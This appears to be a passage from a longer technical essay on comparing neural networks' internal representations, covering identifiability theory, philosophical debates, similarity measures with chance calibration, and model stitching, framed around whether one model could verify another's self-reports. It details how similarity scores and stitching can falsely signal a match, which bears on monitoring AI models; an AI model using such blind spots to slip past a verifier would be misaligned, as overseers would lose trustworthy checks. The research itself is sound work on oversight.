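If two models behave identically, how different can their coordinates be? Roeder and colleagues answered this for the last layer. Their theorem covers models that give each input x a vector f(x), give each possible output y a vector g(y), and compute the probability of y as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Most language models fit this description. In them, f(x) is the last activation before the model picks a token, and g(y) is a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary.

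The theorem compares two such models, whose vectors all have d entries, under these conditions:

- The models assign exactly the same probability to every output for every input.
- The outputs are diverse enough. There must be d pairs of outputs whose differences, g(y) − g(y′), point in d independent directions, and this must hold in both models.

The paper concludes that a single invertible matrix T connects the two representations, so that f₂(x) = T f₁(x) for every input. A similar relation connects the output vectors. T can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, because a matching change to the output vectors can cancel the effect of any invertible change to the representation.

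The proof is short. Dividing the probability of one output by that of another cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

(g₁(y) − g₁(y′))·f₁(x) = (g₂(y) − g₂(y′))·f₂(x)

The d pairs give d equations of this form. If the difference vectors form the columns of matrices L₁ and L₂, the equations become L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x). The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so f₂(x) = (L₂ᵀ)⁻¹L₁ᵀf₁(x). The matrix in front of f₁(x) is T, and it doesn't depend on x.

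The diversity condition is easy to satisfy. For example, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that OpenAI's GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The condition that both models assign identical probabilities is much harder to meet. Two commercial models from different companies usually have different vocabularies, so they don't assign probabilities to the same set of outputs. Their training data and objectives also differ, and so do their answers. If their widths differ too, an invertible T can't exist. Gorbett and Jana likewise treat the guarantee as applying only when architecture, objective and data match.

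The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, where Lindsey's injections worked best and Qwen's unreported detections appeared. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending such results to those layers as an open problem. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were much more linearly related to each other than three earlier layers were. Those models have different widths, so the result suggests that the pattern can hold even when the theorem's conditions aren't fully met.

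Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have nearly the same probabilities but dissimilar representations. They built pairs of models that differ in how they arrange their clusters of inputs and the matching output vectors. Making the output vectors longer makes both models more confident in the same answers, so their probabilities converge while the arrangements stay different. In a simulation, the gap between the probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never rose above 0.001. Language models may be susceptible to this mismatch because often only a few next tokens are plausible, and the rest hardly affect the probabilities.

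A milder difference appeared between two training runs of a network that classifies small photographs. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but their linear similarity was only 0.55. These networks had to represent the images in just two dimensions, which leaves few ways to put each category near all the categories it resembles. In other experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. The theorem therefore gives a verifier a reason to try a linear map, but the verifier must still measure whether the map works for a given pair of models.

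### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore

Philosophers were arguing about how to compare two networks well before language models existed. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space of possible activations, and that concepts with nearby positions have similar meanings. *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2012) traces the idea to a 1979 model of the cerebellum that treated neural networks as geometrical objects. Churchland's standard illustration was a space of faces, with dimensions for properties such as the width of the nose, where faces that look alike lie close together. He drew it with three dimensions but thought that people probably use at least twenty.

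Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within one space. To say that your concept of a dog is close to mine, we would need to know that the dimensions of our spaces mean the same thing. But closeness was supposed to explain what it is for two people's thoughts to have similar meanings. They wrote that asking whether two dimensions mean the same was "just the old semantic identity problem back again". Two networks with different numbers of neurons don't even have the same number of dimensions to match.

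Laakso and Cottrell replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) that one can compare two networks without matching their dimensions. They show both networks the same m inputs and measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. Rotating, mirroring or shifting a whole space doesn't change its distances, and rescaling it doesn't change the correlation. With a neutral state at (0, 0), models A and B from the earlier example have the same three distances: 2 from calm to neutral, 1 from alarm to neutral, and about 2.24 from calm to alarm. Their score is therefore 1, even though A's probe fails on B. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes a similar problem in neuroscience, where researchers try to match the units of a computer model to brain recordings.

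Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five colours. The networks received their input in one of four formats. Three presented the same light readings in different ways, such as decimals or binary digits, and the fourth was little more than each sample's serial number. Networks that shared a format but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87, and those that used different formats of the light readings had correlations above 0.8. Networks with 3 to 10 hidden neurons, all using one format, had an average correlation of 0.934.

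The result is weaker for networks with very different input formats. The formats based on light readings already resembled one another before training, but the serial numbers did not resemble them. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on serial numbers and those trained on light readings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason.

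Comparing distances also misses some matches that a map would find. Suppose model D stores calm at (2, 0) and neutral at (0, 0), as A does, but stores alarm at (0, 4). A linear map that divides the second number by four turns D's coordinates into A's exactly. But neutral's nearest neighbour is alarm in A and calm in D, and the correlation between the two models' distances is about −0.16. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that such differences can arise between runs of a simple linear network that compresses and reconstructs its input. In that network, the training procedure determines which invertible map the output weights undo, and so whether the distances agree. Several of the paper's predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, so it is unclear how often such differences arise in language models.

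### Neural dimensions and semantic dimensions

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, thought it answered a different question. Each dimension in Laakso and Cottrell's spaces was the activity of a neuron, while the dimensions in Churchland's theory of meaning were properties such as nose width. Fodor and Lepore argued that finding similar states in two brains with different numbers of neurons does not show that people with different beliefs can share a concept.

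Fodor and Lepore used the concept of a rock as an example. Suppose my space has dimensions only for hardness, colour and weight. Yours also has one for how alive things are, and you believe that rocks are more alive than turtles. Our concepts of a rock match on every dimension we share, yet Fodor and Lepore doubted that anyone would call them similar. They similarly argued that a pattern of activity in a few neurons could trigger flight in a small brain but do something else, or nothing, if those neurons were part of a larger brain.

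They also doubted that similar content would be enough, even if someone could measure the similarity. A landscape with a tiger may closely resemble one without, and telling the two apart is a large part of what minds are for. Any two things are similar in some respect, and an overall similarity score doesn't show which respect matters.

Laakso and Cottrell showed that one can compare networks without matching their neurons. But Fodor and Lepore seem right that a matching pattern of distances alone doesn't establish shared meaning, and the tiger example is a fair warning for anyone checking self-reports. The reporting model's calm and alarm might differ only slightly in an activation that mostly encodes the topic of conversation, so a high overall score could hide a failure on the one distinction the report is about.

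Verifying a report is easier than building a theory of meaning, because the verifier doesn't need to share all the reporter's concepts. To check "I am calm", it needs to tell the reporter's calm from its alarm. The flight example suggests that the verifier could also change the matched state inside the reporter and see whether the reporter then behaves as a calm or an alarmed model would.

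## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances was an early way to score how alike two networks are. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) gathers about 100 such scores into one software package. Developers could use one to decide which model should check a reporter and which layers to compare. However, a high score does not necessarily mean that the verifier can read the state behind a particular report.

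The measures all start from two tables of activations, X and Y, which researchers make by running the same n inputs through both models. Each table has one row per input and one column per entry of the activation. Corresponding rows must come from the same input, but the tables can have different numbers of columns. When the two models split text into different tokens, researchers often average the activations over each sentence to get one row per sentence. They then centre the tables by subtracting each column's average.

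### Five measures

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars denote the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. XᵀY records how each column of X varies with each column of Y, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA is high when pairs of inputs with large dot products in one model also have them in the other. Rotating, mirroring or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change CKA, but stretching a single direction does.

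Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs within each model, ranks both lists, and correlates the ranks:

RSA = corr(rank(D_X), rank(D_Y))

Laakso and Cottrell correlated the distances themselves. Because RSA uses only their order, any change that preserves the order leaves the score alone.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations:

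CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρᵣ) / r

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) points out that applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the correlations CCA finds, so CCA ignores stretching and skewing as well as rotation. Two variants modify CCA. SVCCA first discards low-variance directions, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

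Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or mirroring one space to fit the other as closely as possible:

distance = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all orthogonal matrices Q

This comparison needs tables of equal width, so researchers can pad the narrower one with zeros. Dividing each table by its length (‖X‖ or ‖Y‖) first makes the measure insensitive to overall scale. The corresponding similarity score is max ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖), where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

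Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) finds the k inputs closest to each input i in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

It depends only on which inputs are neighbours, so distances can change freely as long as the neighbours stay the same.

The calm-and-alarm models from the previous section show how much these choices matter. Model B was a rotated copy of model A, and model D was A with its second number multiplied by four. With calm, alarm and neutral as the three inputs, the scores are:

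| Measure | A and B (rotated) | A and D (stretched) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.64 |
| RSA, ordinary distances | 1 | 0.50 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.85 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

CCA correctly detects that a linear map turns D into A. But with three inputs and two dimensions, it would give a perfect score to almost any pair of models, related or not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that matches on a finite sample become nearly trivial if we allow enough linear transformations. It concludes that we can't say whether models are converging until we specify which transformations count as making no difference.

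### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different media are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In this comparison, images and sentences are the shadows, and the models recover the world that produced them.

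Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and measured neighbour overlap between the two. The overlap was higher for better language models and for more detailed captions. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with most of the differences unexplained.

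They suggest three pressures toward convergence. Every additional task rules out some representations, larger models are more likely to find the best one that remains, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world of discrete events. A model there learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together, and ends up with representations f whose dot products satisfy

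f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The right-hand side depends only on how often the events occur together. If each event has exactly one picture and one description, a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text will learn the same dot products. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover that case.

The argument is about facts in the world that both models' training data reflect. A concept that someone has just injected into a reporter is not such a fact, nor is the reporter's uncertainty about its current answer, so the hypothesis gives much less reason to expect two models to represent such states alike. Human writing about doubt and mood may still make their representations more similar.

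### How similar unrelated models look

Unrelated models should score 0 but usually score higher. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces this to the width of the models and the number of layers that researchers search.

Suppose both tables contain independent random numbers with variance 1. Each column of X will still vary slightly with each column of Y by accident. A single squared covariance averages only 1/(n − 1), but CKA adds up one for every pair of columns. With widths d_X and d_Y, the total averages

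d_X d_Y / (n − 1)

After division by CKA's denominator, the chance score is about d/n for two models of width d, as long as d is well below n. Shi and colleagues derived the average CKA over all possible shufflings of the inputs:

chance CKA = √(r_X r_Y) / (n − 1)

Here r is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that share most of the variance in its activations. If the activations were random numbers, the chance score would be about d/(n + d), where d is the model's width and n is the number of inputs. Two unrelated models of width 1,024 would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs, and two of width 8,192 would score about 0.89 on the same inputs. Real activations tend to vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance scores can be much lower than their widths suggest.

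Greater width also inflates the scores of models that do share a signal. In Gröger and colleagues' example, half the variance in each activation comes from a common signal and the true CKA is 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider. Procrustes scores also rise with width. CCA's chance level instead peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs.

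Chance has a much smaller effect on neighbour overlap. For unrelated models, one model's k neighbours are a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01. The score of 0.16 that puzzled Huh and colleagues is about 16 times the overlap expected by chance for one pair of layers.

The second reason is that researchers rarely know which layers to compare. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 possible pairs of layers, and studies often report only the best score. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues derived an upper bound on this excess, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. They confirmed the effect with layers of pure noise, where the best CKA score rose as the number of layers increased from 2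 to 128.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling. They keep X as it is and reorder the rows of Y, so that one model's activation for an input now sits beside the other model's activation for a different input. Each model's width and variances stay the same, and only the correspondence between inputs disappears. They repeat this many times (200 in their simulations) and record the scores. The threshold τ is the level that only about 5% of chance scores exceed. The calibrated score is

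calibrated = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

With a threshold of 0.50, for example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20, and a raw score of 0.48 becomes 0. A perfect score stays at 1.

When researchers report the best pair of layers, they also have to calibrate the search that found it. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, search all the pairs again, and record the best score. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best still gave inflated results in the noise experiment. The shuffled inputs must also be interchangeable. If a test set contains ten versions of each question, the shuffle has to keep each group of versions together, because breaking up the groups would make chance scores too low.

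Gröger and colleagues used this method to repeat the vision and language comparison on 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' ability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but it stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Calibrated CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Comparing video models with language models gave the same pattern, provided the video models were large enough.

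Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that concentrates on nearby inputs, and found no alignment after calibration. So the models increasingly agreed about which inputs are close together, but not about how close. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's pupil Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

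These results concern pictures and text, but two language models, the usual case for a verifier, can have far more similar representations. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small models that were each trained on separate texts in a single language. They gave the models translations of the same sentences and averaged CKA over 36 pairs of languages. The last layers scored 0.78 when the sentences matched and 0.17 when they were shuffled. With matching sentences, the score was 0.81 for English and French and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

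Those figures come from activations averaged over whole sentences. When Zhou and colleagues matched individual words instead, CKA was 0.38, compared with 0.03 after a shuffle. This is still far above chance. But a self-report is often about a state at a particular moment, so 0.38 is probably more relevant to a verifier than the sentence-level figures.

### Distances, neighbours and the size of the test

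*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the claim that only neighbours converge, because neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap looks at small groups of inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at all the inputs and takes distances into account. Either difference could explain why the trend in neighbour overlap survived calibration and the trend in CKA didn't.

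To separate them, You and colleagues used a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, the overlap was significant for all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size.

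You et al. then gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed. When a 10% mismatch removed about 60% of a link's weight, neighbour overlap fell to 39.2% of its original score and tree overlap to 34.9%. When a 1% mismatch removed about as much, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. Stricter rules are bound to lower the scores, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also faded. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

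In October, Shi and colleagues doubted that the trees add much evidence. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared. The overlap between trees therefore mostly repeats the overlap between nearest neighbours.

They also question the evidence against global convergence. Chance CKA differs between layers, and the layer where it is highest tends to set the threshold for a best-of-all-layers score. If that layer's chance score grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can reverse a rising trend. Across three sizes of Meta's first Llama models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. Across the Pythia models, a family built for research, it changed the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared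 fixed layers instead, using the original study's preparation of the data, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of four families. Three model sizes are too few to establish a trend, so the Llama reversal mainly shows how sensitive the method is. It is still unclear whether models converge globally.

A weakness of neighbour overlap is that it can depend heavily on how many inputs are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested it on much larger sets of inputs and found that agreement on the single nearest neighbour between vision and language models fell 50-fold. Between models of the same medium, it fell by half at most. That would make sense if vision and language models agreed on broad categories, such as dogs and bridges, but not on finer differences within them.

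Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the test itself. With more inputs, each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the measure requires finer agreement. In their experiment, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, overlap stayed fairly stable. Overlap also hardly changed with the number of inputs for Pythia models of the same size trained with different random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices). A developer who wants a verifier that agrees with the reporter on fine distinctions might therefore do best with a closely related model.

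### A near-perfect score for a missing state

Even a measure without these statistical problems could not show that a single report is accurate. In a new example, Model A, the reporter, has activations with two independent coordinates, both centred on zero. The first has a variance of 100 and might encode the topic of conversation. The second has a variance of 1 and encodes the state that the report is about. Model B, the verifier, has only the first coordinate.

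Dividing every product by the number of inputs, which doesn't affect the score, gives

‖XᵀY‖² = 100² = 10,000

‖XᵀX‖ = √(100² + 1²) = √10,001

‖YᵀY‖ = 100

CKA = 10,000 / (√10,001 × 100) ≈ 0.99995

The state is absent from B, so no probe on B could do better than guessing. It makes up about 1% of A's variance, but CKA squares the variances, so losing it lowers the score by only 0.005%. Procrustes similarity is 0.995, and CCA is exactly 1 because B's only coordinate has a perfect match in A. Neighbour overlap would probably reveal this loss, since inputs that are neighbours in B can be far apart in A's second coordinate. Neighbour overlap would be much less sensitive to a state that appeared in only a few inputs.

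If the test inputs never produce the state, none of the five measures can detect the loss. A's second coordinate is then constant, centring removes it, and every score is 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a CKA score generally establishes similarity only on the sampled inputs. This is a practical problem for self-reports about unusual states, which ordinary test sentences may never produce.

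The same thing can happen with real data. Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them until they closely resembled recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Artificial data with a CKA near 1 still did not reveal which one a monkey was attending to as well as the recordings did. There was also no general cut-off for a good score. A Procrustes-based score above 0.5 could be good enough for one set of recordings, while another needed more than 0.8.

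*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) helps explain these failures. It shows that several popular measures amount to how well the two models' decoders agree, averaged over many things one might decode from the activations. A disagreement about one of those things can therefore have little effect on the score.

A low score doesn't prove failure either. Suppose model E carries A's state in a coordinate with variance 1, and its other coordinate has variance 100 and is unrelated to anything in A. The CKA between A and E is about 0.0001, yet a probe could read the state from E perfectly. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) similarly proves that irrelevant noise lowers the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

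A match also doesn't show what the matching activations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance cannot determine this. The confusion of alarm with the word "fire", described in the previous section, could raise a similarity score just as it could make a map look more accurate than it is.

A similarity score also can't show whether a particular statement is true. Developers calculate the score once, from a set of test inputs, so it is the same whether the reporter's statement "I am calm" is true or false. To confirm the statement, a verifier has to examine the reporter's activations from the time the statement describes.

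### Choosing models and layers

Similarity scores are still useful for narrowing the candidates, because they need only activations and no labelled examples. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text from left to right with the encoder of Google's FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. The three left-to-right models had higher CKA with each other than with FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted CKA better than the developer or the source of the training data. Neighbour overlap didn't separate FLAN-T5 from the other three, so a developer's shortlist could depend on which measure they used.

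No measure is clearly the best guide to how models behave. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes tests on language and image models in which Procrustes generally tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA or PWCCA, but other tests produced different rankings. It also describes researchers who altered models' layers to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted while barely changing the models' behaviour.

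When choosing a verifier, it makes sense to use Procrustes alongside CKA because Procrustes is more sensitive to states with little variance. The test inputs should include conversations that put the reporter in the states it will be asked about, and developers can plant the states that rarely occur naturally. They can also pick the best layers on one set of inputs and measure their similarity on another, so that a chance match doesn't inflate the result.

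Developers can then join parts of the two models and run the combination, which tests more directly whether one model can use the other's activations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that such combinations can work well even when the joined activations have a low CKA, so ruling out every low-scoring pair before this test might discard a good verifier.

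## Joining half of one model to half of another

Model stitching runs an input through the early layers of one network, then through a small fitted layer, and then through the later layers of a second network. It tests whether the second network can use the first one's activations, whereas similarity scores only compare the two networks' activations. A stitched network can perform perfectly even when its two halves represent completely different things, so successful stitching doesn't show that one network can verify another's reports, though the two tasks seem similar.

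### How stitching works

If f is the first network and g the second, the joined network computes

h(x) = g_late(T(f_early(x)))

Here f_early is the part of f before the join, g_late is the part of g after it, and T is the fitted layer, also called the stitching layer. T usually multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant, T(a) = Wa + b. Researchers leave both networks unchanged and fit only W and b. In a transformer, they apply the same T to every token's activation. They keep T simple because a powerful layer could learn the task on its own and perform well whatever network came before it.

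For models A and B from the earlier example, T would be the 90-degree rotation that turns B's activations back into A's. A model made of B's early layers, then T, then A's later layers would behave exactly like A.

There are two main ways to fit T, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* calls task loss matching and direct matching. Task loss matching trains T so that the joined network gives the right answer y:

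minimise the average of loss(g_late(T(f_early(x))), y)

In one variant, y is the answer that g itself would have given. Direct matching ignores the answers and makes T reproduce the activation that g would have had at the join:

minimise the average of ‖T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem and needs no labels. Task loss matching is more permissive because it accepts any activation that leads g to the right answer, even one that g would never produce on its own.

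### What the first experiments seemed to show

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced fitted stitching layers to test whether different image classifiers capture the same visual information. They replaced the early layers of AlexNet with layers from other networks and called the results "Franken-CNNs". AlexNet alone chose the wrong category for 43% of test images. With another network's layers and no stitching layer, the error was above 99%, as one would expect if the networks used different coordinates.

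Fitting T removed most of the error caused by the join. When the early layers came from a network trained on the same photographs, the error was 43% at the first of five possible joins and 50% at the last. When they came from a network trained to recognise places, the error rose from 43% at the first join to 65% at the last. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold generic information that is interchangeable between networks, while later layers are more specialised.

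In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined parts of image classifiers that differed in their random starting weights, training data or training method, and usually lost little accuracy. In one comparison, they stitched a network trained on labelled images to one that had learned its features without labels. This lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, although the networks' CKA similarity varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. A weaker network improved when its early layers were replaced with those of a network that was wider, trained on more data or trained for longer.

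Bansal and colleagues called this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. In it, all successful networks have roughly the same internal representations. They argued that networks with very different representations would fail to join. As a control, they put an untrained network in front of a trained one. The joined network did badly, especially at later joins, so T was not powerful enough to solve the task from arbitrary activations.

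Stitching has an advantage over CKA. Irrelevant coordinates can lower a CKA score, but Bansal and colleagues point out that a fitted stitching layer can discard them. Stitching would therefore succeed with model E from the previous section.

### Joining networks that have nothing in common

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reported the first sign of trouble. They joined every pair of 16 small image classifiers at every pair of layers and found that a layer near the end of one network could replace almost any earlier layer of another. They had expected each layer to work best in place of its counterpart. They suspected that T was "hacking" the second network by giving it unrealistic activations that still produced the right answers. Their measurements mostly supported this explanation but were not conclusive.

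Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference with networks whose information they could control. They used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to identify the digit while the colour varied at random, and another learned to identify the colour while the digit varied at random. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers. They fitted and tested T on images in which each digit always had its own colour, so both networks could do the task. At all five joins, the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

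The colour network might still have passed on some information about the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and joined it to a network that read greyscale digits. They fitted and tested T on colour patches, with each colour standing for one digit. Although the images contained no shapes, accuracy was 100% at every join, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on real digits.

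They then removed the first network altogether. They chose ten random vectors, one for each digit, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each to serve as activations. These also joined successfully to the digit network. Larger networks gave more mixed results:

| First half | Second half | Earliest join | Latest join | Score to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of random noise | Photo classifier | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
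| Photo classifier (ten categories) | Birdsong classifier | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Photo classifier | Classifier trained on stylised photos | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Classifier trained on stylised photos | Photo classifier | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The target score is the second network's accuracy without stitching. In the stylised photos, local texture no longer reveals the category, so a network has to rely more on shape. The last row shows that some joins fail. Smith and colleagues suggest that the stylised network already separated its categories less well before stitching. The birdsong classifier reached its target only at the latest join, and the noise failed at the two earliest joins. The digit experiments are better evidence because Smith and colleagues knew exactly what information each half had in those experiments.

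### Why the joined networks succeed

Smith and colleagues think these joins work largely because the activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. T only has to move each cluster to where the second network gives the desired label, whatever produced the clusters.

A simplified case shows how little this requires. Suppose every input in class k gives the same activation mₖ in the first network, and tₖ is any activation that the second network labels as k. T succeeds if it has a matrix W such that

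W mₖ = tₖ for every class k

Such a matrix always exists if the vectors mₖ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Ten random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost always linearly independent. The targets tₖ can be anything, so the first network's activations don't need to resemble the second's. Real activations vary within a class, but T still works if the clusters remain far enough apart. When Smith and colleagues added more noise to their clusters, accuracy fell.

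T can even give the classes the wrong meanings. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined it, but fitted T so that the network would label a 7 as an 8, an 8 as a 9, and so on. This worked, especially when the join was later in the network. Because both halves came from the same network, the second could already recognize a 7 from the first's output, but T overrode this because it was fitted to the wrong labels.

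A verifier built this way would have the same weakness. Suppose developers fit T to labelled examples in which the reporter was calm or alarmed, and the verifier's later layers then label new cases correctly. This would show that the reporter's activations distinguish the two states, but a probe could show that too. It would be little evidence that the verifier's own representation of alarm matches the reporter's, since T could equally have mapped calm to the verifier's pattern for "Tuesday" and alarm to its pattern for "Wednesday". The verifier would also have no particular advantage over a probe in identifying a third state that the developers hadn't labelled, and identifying such states was the main reason to use a second model.

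### Matching activations instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) propose direct matching as a remedy in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers to classify images, then used each matching method to find which layer of a network was most similar to a given layer of the same network. The correct answer is always the layer itself. Task loss matching was right only 64% of the time for the ResNets and 24% for the transformers, while direct matching was right every time.

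Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally receives. They concluded that task loss matching often pushes activations outside the second network's usual range, much as Hernandez and colleagues had suspected. Direct matching discourages this by penalising any departure from the activations g would have had.

The method was less reliable at finding corresponding layers in separately trained networks. Ranking layers by how closely T reproduced the activations found the right one 92.5% of the time in the ResNets but only 25% in the vision transformers. Ranking them by the joined network's accuracy found it 66% and 12% of the time. CKA did slightly better than either, at 96% and 35%.

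Direct matching can also make two compatible networks look incompatible. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined large vision models and found that tiny errors at an early join could grow as they passed through the remaining layers. Fitting T to the second model's final features instead gave better results. At layer 2, one pair of models scored 25.1% when T was trained on the task alone and 51.7% when it was first trained to match the final features. The models were the same both times, so a failed join may only mean that researchers fitted T badly.

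Mai and colleagues also used a control that any stitching study could include. They inserted the same kind of fitted layer into each model on its own to measure how much the layer alone improved accuracy. The joined models were more accurate than this control, so in their experiments, combining the models improved accuracy beyond what the fitted layer alone could.

A deeper problem is that direct matching can still confuse alarm with fire. If the two always occur together in the data, T can map the reporter's pattern for alarm to the verifier's pattern for fire, and the activations will still match closely. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) found this kind of failure in practice in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained one classifier on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the category, then joined it to a classifier trained on normal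 images. On images with the pixel, the joined network agreed closely with the second classifier when the join was at a late layer, whether they fitted T to the answers or to the activations.

### Using inputs that the first network cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore also require the second network to treat two inputs alike if the first network represents them identically. They call this backward compatibility because it concerns the inputs that lead to an activation as well as what happens after it.

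To test it, they take a real image x and start with an image of random noise, x′. They adjust the noise until the first network's activations at the join are almost the same for both:

f_early(x′) ≈ f_early(x)

They make one such x′ for every training image, fit T using g's responses to the artificial images, and test the joined network on real ones. If both networks rely on the same information, g should respond to x′ much as it does to x, and T should still work. If g relies on something that f doesn't use, its responses to x′ will be quite different from its responses to x, and fitting T to them will produce the wrong map.

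In the fire example, we would look for texts that the reporter's early layers represent exactly as they represent a given alarming text. Some would mention fire and some wouldn't, because these layers encode only alarm. The verifier's activations would differ between these texts, but T would receive the same input for all of them and so give the same output. T could no longer reproduce the verifier's activations.

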